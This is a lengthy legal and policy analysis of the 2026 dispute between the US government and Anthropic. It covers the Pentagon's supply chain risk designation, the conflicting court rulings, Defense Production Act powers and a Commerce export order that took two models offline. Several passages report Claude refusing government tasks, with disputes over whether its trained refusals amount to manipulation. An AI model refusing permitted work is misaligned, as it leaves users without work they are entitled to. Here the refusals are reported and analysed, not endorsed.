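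OpenAI argues that supplying models only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model running on the weapon. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. OpenAI is right about weapons that must keep working after an enemy jams their communications, but many drones can rely on a communications link. The restriction makes no difference to the protest search, because analysts can run it in the cloud.

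OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could because it runs its own cloud service. Anthropic told the court that once a partner such as Palantir deploys Claude in a classified system, Anthropic has no access to the model, cannot see how the military uses it and cannot enforce its usage policy. In thezvi's account, by contrast, Claude had external classifiers, and Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. The court filing is the better evidence, although Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control. The filing is also consistent with Amodei's statement to Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike on the Iranian school.

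Cleared staff could notice misuse that a classifier misses. OpenAI promises engineers who help the government, and safety researchers "in the loop". The 27 February contract papers describe the engineers' job as helping government employees set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The engineers might see the request from the officer in the example, but they would be working alongside him to help him rather than to inspect his work. If they objected, they could tell cleared managers at OpenAI but not the public. The contract's oversight section is blacked out, so it is unclear whether it gives them any more power than this.

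### Who should set the limits?

The government bases its argument on democratic accountability. In the June memorandum, Trump wrote that trust in the military is rooted in "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. On this view, a company that restricts how the military uses its model takes over part of a decision that voters gave to the president.

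There are good reasons not to let AI companies limit lawful government uses. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a company may know nothing about the secret intelligence behind an operation. Commanders also need to know before a mission whether a tool will work. Because so few companies make frontier models, a limit they all adopted would amount to national policy that no one voted for.

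But the argument establishes only that elected officials command the military, not that a company must sell its product for every military purpose. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, and he offered to help it switch to another supplier. He also said he knew of no operation that Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed, although the Pentagon had used Claude under them for more than a year.

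The appeal to democracy also applies to Congress, which has never voted on whether the military may rank protesters with purchased data. Under a lawful-use clause, an unelected department lawyer may decide that question, relying on rules the department wrote. A March letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026) criticized the January strategy for its "clear disregard" for mechanisms to ensure legal oversight.

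OpenAI's contract is also awkward for the government. If the ban on surveillance with commercial data works as written, the Pentagon has accepted a limit from one supplier that goes beyond the law, and it can no longer object to such limits on principle. The Pentagon has kept to its principle only if the ban has no effect, in which case OpenAI's assurances to the public are wrong.

Developers argue that they may decline to sell for some uses while the law catches up. This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer knows how its model fails, so if it says the model is too unreliable to kill people without human approval, it is acting much like an engineer who refuses to certify a part. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. That is a good reason for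 independent testing, but Anthropic lost an agreement worth up to $200 million because of its warning, so self-interest doesn't easily explain the warning.

Anthropic's case on surveillance rests less on technical knowledge. The company thinks the law permits too much, and many people would agree, but it has no more authority than anyone else to say what the law should be. It can turn down a sale without such authority, but it would need much more to claim that its limits should bind the government when buying from other companies, and it has not claimed that.

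Declining to sell may not change much. *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* (Republic World) reports that new suppliers told Reuters the Pentagon had cut the time to get them onto classified networks from 18 months or more to less than three. As of 11 September, the department was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The June memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. A developer that declines to sell therefore risks its other national security business.

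The Pentagon would find it much harder to avoid a limit that every supplier accepted. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI developers. The other companies' agreements have not been published, but if they contain the March wording, and the Pentagon follows its plain meaning, the protesters in the example have more protection than Anthropic's refusal alone could give them.

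## Can the government blacklist a developer that refuses its terms?

The government does not have to buy from a developer whose terms it dislikes, and Anthropic accepts this. But in March 2026 the Pentagon went further and designated the company a supply chain risk. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds, and can also keep the supplier's products out of other companies' work for the agency. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company under one statute, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under another. The Pentagon needed to win only one case, so its contractors still may not use Claude in their work for it.

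### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei in person that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might instead compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the meeting from testimony that the government did not dispute. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", and he did not suggest that the model was insecure.

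At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social, his social media platform. He told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase out its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X. He directed his department to designate Anthropic and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

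Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff's access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

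The Pentagon produced the formal documents afterwards. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk the company posed. The next day Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under section 4713.

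The posts and the designations barred different things. Suppose a shipbuilder puts Claude into a missile-warning display for the Navy, uses it in payroll software it runs for a naval base, and lets its marketing staff write brochures with it. Hegseth's post would have made the company give up all three uses or risk losing its military business. The section 3252 designation covered only national security systems, so it would have reached the display but probably not the payroll software. The section 4713 designation reaches both, but not the brochures.

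| Measure | What it barred | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | Any federal agency's use of Anthropic's products | A court has barred most of the agencies Anthropic sued from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | All business between Anthropic and companies that work for the military | Set aside |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in national security systems, whether it sold them directly or as a subcontractor | Set aside |
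| Section 4713 designation | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force |

Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it to ask what the orders meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

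The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. But by then an injunction had suspended every measure except the section 4713 designation. The growth is therefore weak evidence of how a full boycott would have affected the company, though it suggests that Anthropic can survive the one measure still in force.

### Two definitions of "supply chain risk"

In 2010, Congress wrote the rule that became section 3252 because it feared that suppliers in a global technology industry could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to agencies generally. The two definitions look alike, and the courts decided the cases on the words in italics.

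| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an *adversary*" | "*any person*" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise *subvert*" a system's design or operation | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise *manipulate*" a product's design or operation |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise *degrade*" how the system works | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise *manipulate*" how the product works |
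| What the statute protects | National security systems | Information technology products and the data on them |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is "necessary to protect national security" and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". In Anthropic's case, less intrusive measures might have included ending the Pentagon's own agreement with the company, telling Palantir to take Claude out of Maven, or testing each new version of the model more thoroughly. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why they would not work.

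Section 4713 normally requires the agency head to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before deciding. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) explains that the agency head can postpone both if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority", but must provide them as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem. Hegseth used this exception, so Anthropic could contest the designation only after it had taken effect. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

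Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon could hardly consider Claude an urgent danger while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The Pentagon's position has some logic, since a military at war may need to start replacing a tool immediately even if it can't manage without it for months. That explains why the Pentagon needed to plan quickly, but not why it couldn't first spend a week or two hearing Anthropic's side.

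### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended both posts and the section 3252 designation, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay. On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

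Lin first found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the second point. Lin relied mainly on the officials' words for the third. Hegseth had accused the company in a post of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had complained in a memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The punishment also came one day after Amodei publicly explained his refusal.

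The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. Lin answered that the Pentagon had used Claude under the same two restrictions since 2024, praised it, and raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

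The refusal and the publicity came so close together that it is hard to tell which provoked the officials. Michael's memo supports both readings, since it says the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, again when it allegedly asked for a role in approving operations, and again when it turned to the press. Lin's finding is therefore most convincing for the two posts, which went far beyond what a customer needs to do to change suppliers. It is less certain that the Pentagon would have dropped the narrower designations if Amodei had said nothing.

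Courts apply a more lenient First Amendment test when the government reacts to speech as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this test did not apply here, because the government had used its sovereign power when it told private companies not to deal with one another. She added that Anthropic would win even under the lenient test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when she asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

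Lin's second finding concerned due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure. A person can claim this protection if the government publicly disgraces them and also takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work, so it should have had notice and a chance to reply before the orders took effect, unless the government could show a real emergency.

A hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael's memo was based on a mistake. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". But Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and each new version is a separate model that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government submitted no evidence against this and eventually dropped Michael's claim. It argued instead that Anthropic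 might hide a defect in a future version, but conceded that this risk was no greater with Claude than with any other AI model.

Lin's third finding was that the designation violated section 3252. She read "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as describing covert attacks, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. If a supplier became an adversary whenever its stubbornness made the Pentagon doubt it, she wrote, the statute would no longer limit the secretary.

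The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had written this one. Hegseth sent identical letters to six congressional committees saying that no less intrusive measure was available, but the letters didn't discuss any alternatives. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". Lin took the email as further evidence that the stated security reason was a pretext.

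The easiest part of the case was Hegseth's order to contractors, which Lin set aside. The government conceded that no statute allowed the order but never withdrew it, and its lawyers asked her to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote.

Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had violated the separation of powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Lin held that the company had mentioned some procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's own powers. Under Supreme Court precedent, a complaint that a president exceeded statutory authority is not by itself a constitutional claim.

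Judge Lin barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it was retaliatory and came without notice, but she did not hold that a president lacks the power to give such an order. A similar order would be much harder to block in court if the president cited a technical reason, said nothing about the company's politics and gave it two weeks to respond.

### Why the Pentagon won in Washington

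On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on, but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

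Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only one person, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed a brief for the government. The court still upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based the ruling on how Anthropic builds Claude. The company blocks the model from some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and trains it to follow a written set of values. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks manipulates its function. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. He had no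 reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but thought its motives were irrelevant under the statute.

Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, so at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, it would mean something similarly underhand. The majority replied that people often use "manipulate" without implying bad intent, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The wording gives the majority some further support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and chose broader words than "adversary" and "subvert", which it could have copied from the 2010 law.

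The history of the 2018 law supports a narrower reading than the court's. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's statements show that it had different threats in mind. Congress may have written "any person" only to spare agencies from having to prove that a suspicious supplier was working for a foreign power. That would explain the broader wording without treating a supplier's open refusal as a security threat.

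The majority also held that the evidence gave Hegseth "ample support". Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. Media reports that Anthropic put in the record identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January.

Both incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The best documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude. The company did nothing to stop that use, and before the blacklisting Amodei told the Pentagon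 that he had no objection to the use.

The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's law firm commentary *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. This is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation. But the majority asked only whether Hegseth could reasonably see a risk, and under its reading of "manipulate", Anthropic's ordinary training methods were nearly enough to establish one.

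The constitutional claims failed too. The majority held that Anthropic had received due process because the Pentagon notified it promptly and then gave it a fair chance to contest the decision. It rejected the speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term and not for supporting AI regulation. Lin's finding concerned different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position during the dispute.

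Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the oral argument in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks suggest she thought the statute required bad intent. The Clearinghouse summary instead says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to vote with the majority, so the summary probably omits the word "not" by mistake.

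### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different statutes. Judge Lin could not rule on section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing a section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit itself pointed out that a supplier that openly restricts its product can be "any person" who manipulates it under section 4713 without being an "adversary" who subverts it under section 3252.

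The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. On largely the same facts, Lin found retaliation and unfair procedure, and the D.C. Circuit found neither. This is partly because Lin was judging a boycott and a government-wide ban as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only a designation that kept Claude out of Pentagon work. A government looks more vindictive if it tells others to shun a supplier as well as dropping it. But the two courts also read the officials' motives differently. Neither has to follow the other, because appeals from Lin's court in San Francisco go to the Ninth Circuit, which had paused the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

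The D.C. Circuit's approach to notice also fits poorly with its own recent case law. On 18 August it ruled that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before confirming the company's label as a "Chinese military company". Nine days later, Lin relied on that decision and saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently under section 3252. Section 4713 does at least contain an explicit exception for urgent cases. Even so, it is odd that Hesai was entitled to advance notice when Anthropic, an American company with a Top Secret clearance, was not.

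On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (an en banc rehearing). The petition was still pending when the government filed its opposition on 18 November. If the judges refuse, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. In California, Lin's injunction is permanent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the Washington ruling, reported no further action in the California case.

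In the meantime, contractors have to treat the section 4713 designation as binding. They must find out where they use Claude in Pentagon work, including in products they bought, and be careful about what they certify to the department. The Pentagon itself missed the 180-day deadline for removing Claude and was still moving its classified work to other models in mid-September.

Other parts of the government wanted to use Anthropic's technology. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the section 4713 designation was in force at the time. White House officials also met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would want to work with a company it considered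 an intolerable risk.

### Dependable tools and suppliers with conditions

The government's best argument is that an army has to know what its equipment will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer accepts that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review" and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that a supplier that keeps control over the lawful uses of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty for commanders.

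The concern about built-in limits is stronger for AI than for trucks. A buyer can read a truck's speed limit in the manual and plan around it. A model that has learned general values may refuse a request that nobody tested, and its developer may not be able to predict the refusal either. At the argument in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". An officer who gets a refusal during a rescue cannot wait for Anthropic to train a new version.

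Refusing to contract with Anthropic wouldn't have kept Claude out of the military's systems, because Claude also reached them inside other companies' products. The government told Lin this was why it needed a designation. She replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned subcontractors and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to offer ways to deal with them. The Pentagon could probably have banned Anthropic's models in Palantir's contract, though doing the same for every supplier would have taken longer.

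A larger weakness in the argument is that every frontier model is unpredictable in this way. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, which is manipulation on the majority's reading, yet the Pentagon put those models on its classified networks.

The two companies differ in the contract each would accept, and the majority's reasoning has a gap here. Lin found that the disputed bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were purely contractual, while the refusals that met the statutory definition came from Claude's training. If Amodei had signed on 27 February, the model would have been the same the next day and would still have met the definition.

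The Pentagon could answer that a signed agreement matters when a model refuses a lawful use. A supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses has in effect promised to fix the model, while Anthropic had reserved the right not to. That is a sensible reason to prefer OpenAI. It would also explain why Michael kept negotiating after the designation, since a deal would have removed the problem. But it makes the designation look like a way of enforcing a contract demand, and the government gave Lin a different reason in California. It said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract, and a signed agreement would not resolve that concern.

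The opposite danger is that the same reasoning covers almost any supplier that sets conditions. Suppose a satellite company sells the Pentagon image software that blurs the inside of hospitals and refuses to remove the feature. The company is a "person" that has designed its product to deny a function the buyer wants, and its good intentions don't matter. Its only protection would be the requirements that blacklisting be necessary and that less intrusive measures be unavailable, and the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's word on both after a four-page analysis and two working days. According to National Law Review, agencies could now use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military requirements. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that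 this creates uncertainty for contractors.

A threat of designation can work even if the government never carries it out. Hegseth told Anthropic to sign or be designated, and a company without billions in commercial revenue would probably have signed. The next developer that doubts whether its model is safe for some military use has a good reason to keep quiet. That is bad for the Pentagon too, because the developer knows the most about how the model fails.

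The second argument is stronger against the designation the Pentagon actually made. The need for dependable tools justifies leaving Claude out of military systems, and a court should not force the Pentagon to keep it. But that need doesn't justify equating a restriction with sabotage when the supplier disclosed it and the Pentagon had accepted it for two years. Congress could separate the two cases by limiting section 4713 to hidden or malicious interference and giving agencies a plainer power to exclude a product that doesn't meet their needs, without finding that the supplier is a security risk.

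Hidden refusals would still be a legitimate concern under such a law, since even an honest developer can't list them all. An agency could gather evidence about them by running the government version of the model on realistic military tasks and recording how often it refused. The Pentagon already tested each version of Claude before using it, but the record it gave Lin contained no test results showing that the government version was unreliable.

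## Can the government compel a developer or switch off its model?

A supply chain designation keeps a developer's products out of military work but doesn't stop the developer from selling to other customers. Other powers could force a developer to supply a model or to withdraw one from the market. The Defense Production Act probably lets the Pentagon move its orders for an existing model ahead of everyone else's, but probably doesn't let it make a company train a different model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched them off for all its customers. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

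### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he only has to deem this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and Congress has defined "national defense" broadly. An agency uses the power by putting a priority rating on an order. The supplier must then fill that order before unrated or lower-rated ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's alert *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The Act protects a supplier from damages if filling a rated order makes it late for another customer.

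The simplest use of this power on an AI developer would be to give the government priority for computing capacity. If an attack on military networks meant the Pentagon suddenly needed ten times its usual volume of answers from a model, a rated order could make the developer serve the Pentagon before banks and software companies. The government uses the Act in much the same way for steel and missile parts.

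Title I requires the president to make further findings only before controlling how a scarce material is distributed in the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition of using Title I at all. An order telling one developer to serve the Pentagon first would probably not need them.

### Could the Act force a developer to drop its safeguards?

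The Pentagon already had Claude when Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026. The dispute was over two contractual limits on Claude's use, which the Pentagon wanted the company to give up, and not over computing capacity. An order to drop those limits would have been harder to defend than an ordinary priority order.

The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the phrase refers to terms like price and delivery, and that Anthropic had already rewritten its policy for government customers. Both readings are plausible, and no court has decided whether a usage policy counts.

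An order to retrain the model would be even harder to justify. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a Claude trained without its refusals would be a different model from any that Anthropic sells. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it did not normally produce. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist firm, so the order mainly put pressure on a willing supplier. An order to retrain Claude would have required engineers to build something they considered dangerous. Anthropic could also have argued that writing a model's values is expression, which the First Amendment stops the government from compelling.

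Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, are easier to remove because the developer can switch them off without retraining the model. A court might therefore see an order for the unfiltered model as an order for something the developer already has, even if the developer doesn't sell it in that form.

The threat was also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's alternative, the designation. To designate a supplier, he had to find that its product posed a risk to military systems, but to compel it, he would have had to maintain that national defence needed the product. An official could believe both if he thought the military depended on Claude and that this was dangerous while Anthropic set the terms. But the two findings lead to opposite orders, and Hegseth chose the designation. Nobody has yet tested the Act against an AI developer that refuses to sell on the government's terms.

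### Are the Act's powers in force?

As of early December 2026, the Defense Production Act's powers are in force, but most expire on 11 December unless Congress extends them again. Most of the Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. After Congress revived it, the annual defence act moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The powers behind Hegseth's threat were therefore in force in February, but would not have been in early October 2025.

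The Act's current expiry date, 11 December, comes from a stopgap funding law. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date from 30 September, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) confirms that the version Congress passed kept the extension. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it became law on 2 September. The White House budget office has since asked for another stopgap, lasting until 31 March, as Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports. That stopgap would keep the Act in force only if Congress included a similar extension.

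The government has recently used the Defense Production Act mostly to offer companies money. In October, for example, the administration said it would spend $150 million under the Act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the Act until 2031 but narrow the power to compel. The president could use priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. The new condition might not protect AI developers much, because a president could say he needed a frontier model to address the long-running emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

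### The export order of 12 June 2026

Export control law gave the administration a faster way to act against Anthropic. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. The bureau normally changes the regulations by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public notice or comment. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

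Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, when Fable 5 had been available for only three days (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Fable was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offered to few customers because of cybersecurity fears (AP, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, 2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the rules. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

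According to Reuters (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the two provisions he relied on, section 744.22 of the regulations, concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's order also covered people from countries outside that set, such as Canada and Japan, and he didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

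The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It is a better basis for a worldwide order because it isn't limited to particular countries. But it authorises controls on exports and similar transfers, so Commerce still had to show that letting someone use a model was an export.

Anthropic shut the models down for Americans too because it couldn't reliably tell who was American. An IP address can show that a user is in Ohio, but not whether she is a citizen or a student on a visa. Many people also use a model through another company's product, where the developer may know nothing about them except what they type. Anthropic could have required passports, but it couldn't have collected them from all its users within a few hours.

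The order also cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that a week before the order, Trump had told US agencies in a national security memorandum to make sure no company could cut off their access in this way. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight".

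Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That wording suggests he still thought Commerce had been entitled to require one.

### Is a model's answer an export?

The regulations treat several kinds of transfer as exports, including sending a controlled item abroad. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Whether either rule applies to a frontier model depends on what the other person receives.

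| What happens | Is it an export? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the model's weights to a server abroad | Yes | The model itself leaves the country |
| A foreign engineer in San Francisco works directly with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | The engineer has the technology itself |
| A foreign student in Ohio asks the model a question | Probably not | The student gets an answer, not weights or source code |
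| A user in Paris asks the same question | Probably not | The weights stay on the developer's servers |
| An answer explains how to build controlled cyberattack software | Arguably | The answer may itself be controlled technology |

The weights fit the law best, but a ban on exporting them would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, who Rozenshtein warned might include researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

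In the Ohio student's case, Commerce would have to show that an answer "releases" the model. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also classified cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover. Someone who uses a model over the internet is in much the same position as a cloud customer, since the computation happens on someone else's machine and only the result comes back.

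Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities in this way. If training on enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, Commerce could argue that access to the model eventually transfers the technology.

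Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Someone with the object code can try to work backwards to the source, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answer one either.

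The comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can be an export. For the user in Paris, the comparison with cloud computing is better. Distillation is a poor reason for banning everyone, since it takes far more questions than an ordinary user sends. The risk of distillation might justify limits on bulk use or checks on suspicious accounts. If that risk were enough to justify a ban, Commerce could make the same argument about every frontier model that foreigners can use.

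Commerce might have done better to control particular answers. The regulations define technology to include information "necessary" for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's output. A working method for breaking into a power grid could qualify, though ordinary output such as a recipe would not. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, so to defend a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

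Another rule, Section 744.6, already restricts the support, including services, that Americans may give foreign military intelligence, even when they export nothing. Commerce could have used it to forbid Anthropic from serving a Chinese military intelligence unit, but not to ban every foreign national.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. The House evidently saw a gap in the law. The Senate had not passed the bill when Lutnick sent his letter. The House vote makes it harder to describe Commerce's position as settled law, though it doesn't prove that existing law excludes remote access, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt.

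### Sanctions law and the Legion lawsuit

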